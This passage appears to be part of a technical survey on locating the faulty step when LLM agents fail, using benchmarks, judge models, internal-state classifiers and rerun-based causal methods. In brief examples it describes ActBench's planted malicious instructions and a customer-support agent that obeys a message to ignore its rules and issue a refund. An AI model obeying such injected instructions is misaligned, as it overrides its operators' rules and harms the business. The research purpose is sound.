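Suppose the hotel agent's planner makes up a free-cancellation offer at step 4. At step 6 a verifier, which is supposed to check such claims against the hotel's website, approves the booking anyway. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so both are decisive errors, and Who&When labels the earlier one, the planner's, as the faulty step. TraceElephant instead labels the step at which failure became inevitable. That is the verifier's approval at step 6, because a working verifier would still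 have stopped the booking after step 4. A judge that picks the planner would therefore be marked correct on Who&When and incorrect on TraceElephant.

Taken literally, TraceElephant's formula would rarely label any step before the last few as faulty, because a model could always happen to notice an earlier mistake and repair it. Chen and colleagues avoid this by moving the label to a later step only when a component there was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake. The correct label therefore depends on how clearly the agent's designer assigned those responsibilities.

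The definitions could often give different labels. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a full reading of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the run contained evidence against the error before it failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The number of these runs that would get two labels depends on how often someone had a duty to act.

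Experts labeled the faulty steps in both benchmarks by reading the logs. They did not rerun each failure with each step corrected, so accuracy on these benchmarks measures how often a judge agrees with expert readers.

### The 2025 starting point

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 systems, but those systems have much in common. For 126 of the failures, a program called Captain-Agent assembled a new team of agents for each task. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a fixed team under an orchestrator. All the teams ran on GPT-4o and worked on research questions or time-consuming web tasks.

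Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The researchers then gave the same job to a language model, which either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it declared an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the faulty component and 14.2% for identifying the faulty step.

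The second figure is hardly better than chance. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a random guess finds the labelled step in almost the same set of failures. Random guesses were right in 16% of the Captain-Agent traces and 6% of the longer Magentic-One traces, which works out at about 13% overall.

Part of the difficulty was that the logs held only outputs, which Chen and colleagues judged too little to attribute at least 21% of the failures reliably. Some labels also leave out what a developer would most want to know, because a label that names a responsible agent cannot record a fault in the harness or at the model provider. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 45% of the Magentic-One failures ended when the provider's content filter crashed the run and the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had produced.

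*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have more than one reasonable explanation. On this view, language models look bad at attribution largely because the benchmarks accept only one answer. The experts' doubts about 15–30% of the labels partly support this, but they can't account for judges missing the labelled step 86% of the time.

### The same failures with and without inputs

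TraceElephant tests how much better a judge does with a complete log. Its 220 failures come from Captain-Agent (85), Magentic-One (91) and SWE-agent (44). SWE-agent is a single loop, so its "components" are functions such as planning, orchestration and tool use.

Three annotators with at least a year's experience of debugging such systems labelled the failures. Their first, independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed on all. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the traces evenly among the annotators in the first round, so it's unclear how many traces the agreement figures cover.

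Other teams of annotators have agreed more closely. *AgentRx* (2026), the constraint-checking system described earlier, includes 170 labelled failures from 11 kinds of task and reports an agreement of 0.89. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators who classified failures on a software-engineering benchmark reached 0.929, but they were judging matters such as whether the agent or a defective task was at fault, which is easier than finding which of 25 steps went wrong. The figures also come from different statistics and tasks, so they don't show which team was more careful.

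In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-4o, tools to list the outputs of all steps, open the input and output of any one step, and submit its answer. They then removed parts of the record. The metadata in the table includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

| What the judge could read | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
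| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Every row uses the same failures and labels, so the comparison is good evidence that logging inputs helps a reader find the fault. The improvement of up to 76% reported in the paper's abstract is the relative gain in step accuracy from 17% to 30%. Even with the full trace, the judge picked the wrong step in seven out of ten failures.

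Accuracy also depended heavily on how the judge read the full trace. Giving it everything in a single prompt led to 62% accuracy for the component and 28% for the step, not far behind the judge with tools. Reading one step at a time gave a similar component accuracy, 61%, but only 17% for the step. Halving did worst, at 39% for the component and 13% for the step.

For all these figures, the judge was given the right answer to the task or, for SWE-agent, told whether the software tests passed. Without this information, the figures for the judge with tools fell to 59% and 26%. A developer investigating a complaint about a 170-euro room often knows what should have happened, but that information is usually unavailable to a program that scans thousands of runs overnight.

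### Which faults are hard to find

Components that deal with the outside world caused about half or more of the failures in TraceElephant. In Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, these were mainly the components that searched and browsed the web, and in SWE-agent, the one that edited code. Chen and colleagues suggest that websites and file systems often return noisy or unexpected results. Orchestrators and planners caused another 18–29% of failures.

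Component accuracy is easy to overrate. If one component causes half of a system's failures, a judge that always blames it scores 50% without reading the log. In a later test on Who&When, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, named the right component in 61% of Magentic-One failures but the right step in only 7%, so most of its correct component answers came without finding the faulty step.

In Magentic-One, errors near the start were the hardest to locate. Chen and colleagues divided the faulty steps into three groups by when they occurred, and the judge's step accuracy was 8% for the early group, 19% for the middle and 52% for the late. Most of the system's faulty steps came early, where the judge was least accurate.

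An early error tends to look reasonable when it happens. Suppose an orchestrator asks for hotels in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when the employee is travelling to Cambridge in England. The search works, the planner picks a good room within the limit, and nothing in the next ten steps looks wrong. The first visible sign may be a failed attempt to match the hotel with a train. Late errors more often leave a contradiction or an error message beside the faulty step. However, early errors aren't harder to find in every design. In Captain-Agent and SWE-agent, step accuracy was fairly steady for errors from the start of the log to the end.

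With the full trace, the judge's accuracy was almost the same for all three systems:

| System | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent, a team assembled for each task | 67% | 31% |
| Magentic-One, a fixed team | 67% | 31% |
| SWE-agent, a single loop | 64% | 30% |

TraceElephant can't settle whether dividing an agent makes its faults easier to find, because the three systems it compares differ in several ways. SWE-agent repaired software and the judge got test results, while the other two answered questions and the judge got the correct answers. The systems also differ in how many components the judge has to choose from.

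### Newer judges

GPT-4o was already an old model when TraceElephant appeared in 2026. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave the output-only logs of Who&When to five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Judge | Captain-Agent: component | Captain-Agent: step | Magentic-One: component | Magentic-One: step |
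|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

These judges found the faulty step far more often than the 2025 rate of 14.2%, even though the logs still omitted all inputs. The earlier finding that language models can rarely locate a faulty step no longer holds for short traces. But on Magentic-One's traces, which average 29 steps, the best judge still missed the step about 60% of the time.

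The differences between the models are less reliable. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, so the tests appear to have used only 63 Captain-Agent failures and 28 from Magentic-One. If so, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column amounts to a single failure, and each figure in that column has a 95% uncertainty of about ±18 percentage points. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so its labels may have been in the newer models' training data.

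Zheng and colleagues also tested seven open models with at most 7 billion parameters, and argue that larger judges aren't reliably better. That was true among the small models. But they call the commercial models' advantage on the Magentic-One traces modest, which is hard to accept because the weakest commercial model found the faulty step in 25% of the traces, compared with 11% for the best small model given the same kind of prompt.

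Even a recent model can miss the faulty step in most failures. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, another model from the same OpenAI family, on nearly all of Who&When. Reading one step at a time, it found the faulty step in 32% of Captain-Agent failures and 19% of Magentic-One failures. Different prompts and a different sample may explain some of the gap between Luna and the other models in its family. Step accuracy means little unless we know which model judged the log and how it read it.

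A judge can find more of the faulty steps if it first turns the log into a graph of causes and effects and then works back through it. Jin and colleagues tested this method, called CHIEF, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge. It found 40% of the faulty steps in Captain-Agent traces, compared with 30% when the same judge read one step at a time. On Magentic-One the gain was smaller, from 21% to 24%.

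A convincing explanation from the judge isn't strong evidence that it chose correctly. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared three models as judges, each with text only, with read access to the files, and with a sandbox for running code. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, agreed with people at a kappa of 0.833. The weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task and gave plausible defences of the agent.

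### Using the judge's internal states

Some methods use the judge's hidden states instead of its written answer. As the judge reads a log, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The developer needs an open-weight judge to access these states, but the agent that failed can run on any model.

Zheng and colleagues took the hidden state $x$ at the last token of each step, standardised it to $\hat{x}$, and trained a simple classifier to give it a score:

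$$s(x) = w \cdot \hat{x} + b$$

The classifier learned the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from failures whose faulty step was known. For a new failure, it picked the step with the highest score. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the reader, it found 48% of the faulty steps in Captain-Agent traces and 29% in Magentic-One traces. The best prompting method for the same model found 14% and 7%. With the classifier, the small open model came close to the accuracy of the commercial judges.

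They conclude that the model has the information and fails to express it. Another explanation is that the classifier, which trained on labelled failures from Who&When that the prompted model never received, may have learned patterns specific to that benchmark, such as which kinds of step the experts tended to blame. They also tried the classifier at two places in every layer, and the paper doesn't explain how they chose which results to report. If they picked the best place for each model after seeing the test results, the figures would be too high.

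A second experiment gives their view some support. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Zheng and colleagues found one group of heads that often attended most to the faulty step and another that most influenced which step number the model wrote. They then added a signal to the second group that favoured the step indicated by the first group. This raised the model's own step accuracy from 14% to 30% on Captain-Agent traces, but only from 7% to 11% on Magentic-One. The method needs no labels for the failure under investigation, though they used labelled failures to select the first group of heads.

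Jin and colleagues built a larger system of this kind, ReCast, around the open model Qwen3.5-27B. For each action in the log, it averages the hidden states over the action's tokens in a few selected layers and adds a measure of how far the step departs from the average step in successful runs. A small network then processes the whole sequence and ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the faulty one. They trained the network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. Most of the labels for the failed runs were the judgments of other models. At least two of three commercial models agreed on the faulty step in 1,112 of these runs, and people settled the other 384.

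Learning from successful runs alone is not enough to find the faulty step. OAT trains only on successful runs and blames the step that departs most from them. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it found 10% of the faulty steps in the Captain-Agent part of Who&When, below the 16% expected from random guessing. The most unusual step may be harmless, and a fatal mistake can look ordinary. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that successful runs contain no information about which error makes a run fail.

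### Injected failures and natural ones

Some recent papers report accuracies above 80%, but on failures that researchers made on purpose. *Who&When Pro*, published in July 2026, contains 12,326 such failures, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks and including tasks with images and video. For each one, the researchers replay a successful run exactly up to some step, insert an error there, and keep the result only if the run now fails. This way, they know the faulty step without having to infer it from the log.

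Jin and colleagues tested the same methods on natural and injected failures. The table gives step accuracies, and the AFTraj-2K benchmark contains both kinds of failure:

| Failures | Origin | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Captain-Agent | Natural | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Natural | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | Natural | 13% | 29% | 36% |
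| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Natural | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| AFTraj-2K | Mixed | 11% | 54% | 84% |
| Who&When Pro, text tasks | Injected | 26% | 64% | 91% |

The injected failures are easier to locate partly because their traces are short. The text traces in Who&When Pro average 6 steps, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time, while the TraceElephant traces in this test average 25 steps. The injected failures are also easier because everything before the inserted error comes from a run that succeeded, so the judge meets no earlier decisive mistake. A natural failure may contain several mistakes, some of which the agent repaired.

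ReCast had a further advantage in the last two rows because it trained on other failures from the same benchmark, whereas for the natural failures it used its separate training set. All these differences favor the last two rows, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A developer with a 25-step failure from a real agent should expect accuracy closer to 27–36% than to 91%.

Those lower figures may still overstate how well the method works on an unfamiliar agent, because ReCast's training runs came from Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, the same two systems that produced the natural test failures. A company that designed its own agent would have to label some of that agent's failures to find out how well the method works on it.

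Injected failures are useful for training because nobody has to label them by hand. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on injected faults and altered reruns. On Who&When, it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18%. Jin and colleagues quote its scores there as 37% for Captain-Agent and 21% for Magentic-One. The commercial judges that Zheng and colleagues prompted without special training now score higher, though the test samples differ. *AgenTracer*'s statement that the best reasoning models generally score below 10% is also out of date.

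### Asking for a shortlist

A method that rarely ranks the faulty step first can still save work if it usually ranks that step near the top. On TraceElephant's Captain-Agent failures, ReCast ranked the labelled step first in 36% of cases and in its top five in 78%. MASPrism, another method that uses a model's internal signals, ranked it first in only 19% but in its top five in 75%.

A shortlist also helps with the kind of mistake judges make. If a judge names only the verifier in the free-cancellation example, the developer may never look at the planner. With both steps listed, the developer can open their recorded inputs, compare each input with what the component did, and choose which step to correct and rerun.

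## What does changing one step and rerunning show?

A reader can interpret a log correctly and still not know what caused the failure. The hotel log shows that memory returned the wrong limit, but only a rerun with the correct limit can show whether the planner would then have chosen a cheaper room.

### Causes and coincidences

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that every label someone assigns by reading a finished run has the same problem. The reader can see that a mistake came before a failure, but the mistake may be just as common in runs that succeed.

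One example comes from ActBench, a collection of tests with malicious instructions planted where an agent will read them. In 84.9% of the runs where the agent did something unsafe, the instructions had arrived in a response from a service the agent used. But 84.6% of the labelled test cases put the instructions there, so the high share doesn't by itself show that agents trust these responses too much. After adjusting for the kind of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so the data don't show that either source is more dangerous.

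Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames something in an agent's history to save the run at that point, change only that part of the history, and continue the same agent from both versions. They list four kinds of change:

| Change to the history | Example in the hotel run |
|---|---|
| Repair an error | The limit reads 150 instead of 180 |
| Keep the text but change its apparent source | The 180-euro limit appears to come from the user, not from memory |
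| Substitute harmless text of the same length | Unremarkable messages replace the earlier search results |
| Insert an error, an outdated value or a summary | A run that received the correct limit of 150 now receives 180 |

The third change separates the effect of a history's length from the effect of its content. The second change can have a large effect. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a wrong claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

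Changing the history doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken. Suppose the developer corrects the limit after the agent has booked the room. The rerun then shows how the agent behaves when it reads a limit of 150 after booking a room for 170, a situation that may never occur in a real run. To measure the whole effect of the wrong limit, the developer has to restart from a point before memory returned it.

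Pakhomov and Nijkamp would still accept a judge that only reads logs if someone had checked its accuracy on a representative set of failures with causes confirmed by reruns. Their paper is mainly an argument, and they haven't yet run the full experiment they propose. They also note that no existing method that alters runs reports how closely its restored runs match the originals.

### Comparing many runs of the same task

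Even without changing a step, rerunning a task gives more evidence than a single log. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents FAMAS, which reruns a failed task 20 times and looks for actions that recur in the failed runs but are rarer in the successful ones. Testers of conventional software have long used the same idea to find faulty lines of code.

Agents can describe the same action in many different words, so a language model first converts each log into a list of components, actions and resulting states, and then groups the entries that mean the same thing. FAMAS can then count how often each action occurs. If $F$ runs failed, and an action appears in $f$ of them and in $s$ successful runs, its basic score is

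$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{f}{F}+\frac{f}{f+s}\right)$$

Suppose 12 of the 21 runs fail, and a badly worded web search appears in 10 of the failures and 2 of the successes. Its score is $\frac{1}{2}(10/12 + 10/12) \approx 0.83$. Writing a plan, which happens in all 21 runs, scores $\frac{1}{2}(12/12 + 12/21) \approx 0.79$. The scores are close, even though writing a plan doesn't distinguish failures from successes. FAMAS therefore adjusts the basic score, for example by giving more weight to actions that recur within the failed run and less to repetitions across the other runs.

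On Who&When, FAMAS identified the right component in 57.6% of failures and the right step in 29.3%. With the basic score alone, step accuracy was 21.2%. On the long Magentic-One runs, FAMAS found 41% of the faulty steps, about as many as the strongest 2026 judges, even though it used an older open model, Qwen2.5-72B. On the Captain-Agent runs, it found 24%, about half as many as those judges.

FAMAS never alters a step, so its evidence is only correlational. If a bad search always leads the agent to report that it found nothing, the report appears in the same failed runs as the search and gets the same basic score. The method also needs some reruns to succeed, because if all 21 fail, the basic score favours the most common actions.

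### Editing a message and resuming

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and rerunning the agent from there. A language model first splits the failed run's log into trials, each starting with a new plan, because the agent may make a different fatal mistake in each one. For each trial, the model names a suspected step and edits either the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions to a worker. The harness then restores the checkpoint at that step, inserts the edited message and lets the agent continue.

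Ma and colleagues run each edit three times because the agent's behaviour varies. If at least two runs succeed, they count the diagnosis as validated. Otherwise, a second model judges whether the agent carried out the edit and whether it got further than before. If the agent carried out the edit in at least two runs, the diagnosis is partly validated when those runs made clear progress and refuted when they didn't. The remaining cases are inconclusive.

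| Tasks | Edits tested | Successful reruns | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, web tasks from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, research questions from GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Easier GAIA questions | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus, school mathematics | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

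Rerunning can refute a diagnosis that might otherwise lead a developer to spend time on the wrong problem. In one run, the agent had to find the scheduled arrival time of a particular Florida train. The model's diagnosis was that the web-browsing worker had failed to find a data file, so the edit added an instruction to open it. The worker had already opened that file, and the reruns failed even though it followed the new instruction.

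Inconclusive results can also help reveal missing tools. In another run, the edit told the worker to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a research paper. The worker had no tool for this, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the link. Ma and colleagues added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files. DoVer's edits could then repair three of the inconclusive cases.

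The table doesn't show how much of the success was due to the edits, because an agent that fails once may succeed on a rerun without any edit. Suppose an unedited rerun from the checkpoint would succeed 30% of the time. DoVer would then count a useless edit as a validated diagnosis about 22% of the time, which is how often at least two of three reruns would succeed ($3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 \approx 0.22$). Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods in which the model criticises and revises its final answer, and neither repaired any of the 26 GAIA failures from Who&When. But those methods act at the end of the run, so unedited reruns from the same checkpoint would be a fairer comparison. DoVer's main results don't include them.

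*REFLECT* (2026) also repairs a suspected step and reruns the agent, but it uses the result to revise the diagnosis. Lin, Wang and colleagues report that it located errors more accurately on four benchmarks than other methods using the same judge model, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool use. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it also includes the kind of control that DoVer needs. One control adds a placebo message, and another makes a repair at the wrong step. If either rescues the run as often as the intended repair, the result doesn't support the diagnosis. However, the main test runs at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2, so randomness in the model's output could explain some of the difference between them.

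Letting a judge run tests doesn't always help much. When Chen and colleagues let TraceElephant's judge change a suspected step's input and rerun the next few steps, the judge's step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Blaming a step if any replacement works

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test every step before the final answer instead of starting with a suspect. For each step $i$ of a failed run, a language model writes $K$ small corrections. The method tries each one and works out what would happen in the rest of the run. The step is held responsible if any correction turns the failure into a success:

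$$R_i = \max_{k=1,\dots,K} \mathbb{1}[\text{the run succeeds with correction } k \text{ at step } i]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. With $K=3$, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). It repaired 52.4% of failures on school mathematics problems, 44.5% on medical browsing tasks, 41.2% on programming tasks and 21.9% on hard web-search questions.

Bonagiri and colleagues ran the corrected programs for the programming tasks. On the other three benchmarks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a language model predicted or judged the outcome without a real rerun. They checked 30 repairs by hand from each of the two web benchmarks and confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could decide. They didn't check any repairs by hand in mathematics, where CausalFlow had its highest repair rate.

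The model that wrote the corrections also had the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of corrections that worked fell from 63% to 41% on the hard search questions and from 65% to 59% on the medical tasks. The share hardly changed on mathematics and rose on programming. A developer investigating a new failure may not have the right answer, so the lower figures for web tasks are more realistic.

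The rule itself is a bigger problem, because the more corrections the method tries at a step, the more likely it is to blame that step. Suppose each correction has a 10% chance of rescuing the run. The chance that at least one of $K$ corrections succeeds is $1-0.9^K$, which is 27% for three tries and 65% for ten. If a run has ten such steps and the method tries three corrections at each, it has a 96% chance of blaming at least one step ($1-0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$).

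One of the paper's checks suggests that many different steps can pass the test. Bonagiri and colleagues tried five corrections at each of 1,175 steps from failed runs, and at least two corrections worked at 851 of them. On mathematics, at least two worked at about six steps per run. This is difficult to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that only one to three steps pass in many failed runs and that failures are therefore localised.

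CausalFlow's reported precision doesn't show whether the steps it blames were at fault. A blamed step counts as correct if some correction to it makes the run succeed, which is the same test CausalFlow used to blame the step. Taken literally, this definition would always give 100%, so the reported figures of 68% to 84% presumably come from repeating the test, and may show how often a successful correction works again. It would be more informative to report how often corrections at each step succeed and how often a rerun succeeds without any correction.

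### Drawing the same step again

Shah's Causal Agent Replay keeps the recorded actions before a step, has the same model choose that step again from the same context, and lets the agent continue. Because the model chooses the new action, Shah doesn't need to supply a better one. The method repeats this many times and compares the share of failures with the original result. If 6 of 20 new runs fail, the estimated failure rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 52%.

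*AgenTracer* replaces actions with correct ones, which shows where better guidance would have been enough to save the run. Redrawing a step instead shows whether the same model, in the same position, often makes a different choice that avoids the failure. If the hotel planner always picks the 170-euro room when the limit is 180, redrawing its choice has no effect, but changing the limit in its context might lead it to pick another room. Shah's method also allows this kind of change, and it can force an action, edit the history or switch to another model.

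When the agent continues from a redrawn step, it also chooses every later step again, so an early step can seem important when it isn't. One of Shah's examples is a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund and then issues it. Suppose that when the agent makes the decision again, it chooses the refund 30% of the time:

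| First step redrawn | Failure rate | Fall from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | 70 points |
| Decide to give a refund | 30% | 70 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 points |

Looking up the order did no harm, but redrawing that step also gives the agent another chance to refuse the refund. We therefore can't distinguish the first two steps by the size of their effects. Shah solves this with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, it selects the decision to give the refund, because redrawing any later step no longer saves the run.

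The rule finds the last good opportunity to avoid a failure, which may come after the original mistake. In the earlier example, the planner invented a free-cancellation offer and the verifier approved it. If the verifier would reject the offer half the time when rerun, the rule selects the verifier, which agrees with TraceElephant's label but not with Who&When's. The result also depends on how many times the developer reruns each step. With few runs, the confidence interval for a small late effect will include zero, and the rule will pick an earlier step.

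Shah tested the method only on two synthetic cases with known causes. In one, a three-step process, the method correctly identified the middle step as decisive. These tests confirm that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how accurately the method finds faults in real agents.

*Before the Fall* applies a related idea to real failures of small open models in simulated calendar, refund, email and inventory tasks. It compares how often the agent fails when it resumes partway through a failed run with how often it fails when it starts afresh. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point from which the agent was much more likely to fail than from the start. The test didn't find a step at which the other 12 had clearly gone wrong, because in 5 the agent already tended to fail from the start and in 7 the results were too unstable to classify.

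### When failure takes two mistakes

Testing one step at a time gives misleading totals if the run fails only when two steps both go wrong. Shah's second synthetic case works this way. Both steps went wrong in the original run, but each has only a 0.3 chance of going wrong when redrawn, independently of the other:

| Steps kept as they were | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.3 |
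| Second only | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

If the developer redraws only the first step and keeps the second, the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, a reduction of 0.7. Redrawing only the second step gives the same reduction, so the two add up to 1.4. But redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 0.91, so adding the separate results overstates the steps' combined effect. If the developer lets the agent continue normally after redrawing the first step, the agent redraws the second step as well. The first step then gets credit for a reduction of 0.91 and the second for 0.7, which raises the total to 1.61.

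Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the combined effect between the steps. Start with both steps redrawn and put the original mistakes back one at a time. If the first step's mistake goes back first, the chance of failure rises from 0.09 to 0.3. If it goes back after the other mistake, the chance rises from 0.3 to 1. The first step's Shapley value is the average of these increases:

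$$\phi_1 = \frac{(0.3-0.09)+(1-0.3)}{2} = 0.455$$

The second step gets the same value, so the total is 0.91, the true combined effect. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third step that had no influence, for a total of 0.909.

The calculation requires a lot of compute for real agents. A run of 40 steps has about a trillion possible combinations of kept and redrawn steps, so Shah samples random orders in which to put the original steps back. Even 100 orders, with 20 runs for each of the 41 combinations along the way, would take 82,000 runs ($41 \times 100 \times 20$).

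Keeping a late step while redrawing an earlier one can also create runs that make little sense. If the hotel agent now searches in a different city, keeping the original booking step forces it to book a room that the new search never returned. The calculation still produces a share of the blame, but part of it comes from runs the agent would never have produced.

### Time, money and side effects

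Even without Shapley values, tests can take much longer than reading a log. FAMAS takes about 105 minutes per failure on average, and up to 248 for the more complex runs. CausalFlow is much cheaper because its tasks are short and it usually predicts outcomes instead of rerunning the agent. Its model calls for all four benchmarks cost about $85, or 15 cents per repair, including the original runs.

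A reliable test needs more runs than most of these methods use. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time when it continues unchanged and 40% of the time after a repair. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 80 runs with the repair and 80 without it. DoVer makes three runs per edit, which may be enough to detect a repair that almost always works on a task that otherwise almost always fails, but not a moderate effect.

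Rerunning an agent from a changed step also requires making it restartable, which Ma and colleagues describe as substantial work. They adapted an existing debugging program for Magentic-One and built their own checkpoints for the mathematics agent. Agents whose components run at the same time would need further changes.

Rerunning an agent with real tools can repeat the harm that the developer is trying to explain, such as a leak of a customer's data. Mock tools prevent this, but the developer has to replace or block every tool the agent could call, because changing a step may lead the agent to use tools it didn't use in the original run.

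### Why a successful repair may miss the original fault

A repair can work by compensating for a fault somewhere else. In the hotel run, a developer could tell the planner to choose a room below 150 euros whatever memory returns. The planner would then probably book a suitable room, and DoVer's test would count the diagnosis as validated. But the planner had stayed within the limit it received, and memory would still return 180 to any other component that asks for the limit. DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, even when a worker or tool caused the problem, so it is especially likely to produce this kind of repair. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, which is why they measure successful repairs instead of agreement with a single labelled step.

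A failed repair doesn't rule out the suspected step either. The agent may have ignored the edit or lacked the tool to carry it out, or a second mistake later on may have made the run fail again.

When several repairs work, the developer can choose between them by checking whether each component responded correctly to the input it received. In the hotel run, this check points to memory. The developer can then correct the stored limit and rerun other bookings that used it. If those also come back under 150 euros with the planner unchanged, there is evidence from more than one run that memory was at fault.

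## When can a fault not be assigned to one component?

In the hotel run, the developer can assign the fault to memory because the other components responded correctly to the inputs they received. This method works only if each component has requirements that someone can check and the components' mistakes have separate causes. Otherwise, the developer may be unable to assign the fault to one component, even with a complete log and an exact replay.

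### Three learned parts and one bad caption

The best-documented example is a photo-captioning system that predates today's agents, which Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) examined in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. The system has three parts, each trained on examples. A visual detector lists words for what may be in the picture, with a confidence score for each. A sentence generator, which has no access to the picture, turns the words into the 500 most likely captions. A reranker compares these captions with the picture and picks one.

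For one photograph with no blender in it, the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender" with a fairly low score of 0.57. The generator then wrote a sentence about an unlikely scene, and the reranker picked that sentence despite the doubtful word. Kästner and colleagues, who discuss the same example, add that the sentence was only 108th on the generator's list, but none of the top sentences was particularly good either. Each component performed somewhat badly, but the detector had given the word a low score, and the other two were working from flawed input.

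Repairing a component can even make the result worse, which Nushi and colleagues call a non-monotonic error. For another photograph, the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. They removed "computer" from the detector's list and gave full confidence to the correct words, including "teddy", "bear", "wearing" and "glasses". The generator had learned that bears rarely wear glasses, so its new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear.

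The researchers therefore measured how much repairing each part would help, rather than which part was at fault. Building a better detector takes months, so they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to imitate one. For 1,000 photographs, workers corrected the detector's lists of objects and activities. Others struck out captions that were badly written or made no sense. They weren't shown the photograph, since the generator doesn't have it either. For the reranker, workers chose the best of its top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining parts and had workers rate the new captions.

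| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Sentence generator | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. The largest gain came from repairing the reranker, but that doesn't show that the reranker made the most mistakes. The reranker comes last, so a person choosing among ten captions can reject the ones that an earlier mistake has spoiled. Even this repair was limited, because for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found no good caption among the ten.

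Correcting the detector's output did not always improve the generator's captions. Correcting only the activities changed the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, a drop small enough to be chance, and led to captions such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the right word was "guitar", which wasn't in the system's dictionary. No component had malfunctioned, but the choice of dictionary had made the correct caption impossible.

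Over all 1,000 photographs, the separate repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, or 27.5 in total, and the three together gained 29.1. So a developer deciding where to spend money could treat the parts as nearly independent, though that would be badly wrong for the teddy bear. All the repairs and ratings cost $1,850. Developers of agents could copy the method by having people correct a planner's plans or a memory's search results on a sample of tasks, but those people would need to understand the tasks.

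### When is one wrong output a bug?

Kästner and colleagues trace these difficulties to the lack of a specification. In their tax program, a deduction is either right or wrong for a given income. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for a good caption, which is why developers use machine learning for such tasks. Developers also expect a learned component to be wrong sometimes. Getting 30% of answers right may be welcome on a hard problem, while 99% may be only acceptable on an easier one.

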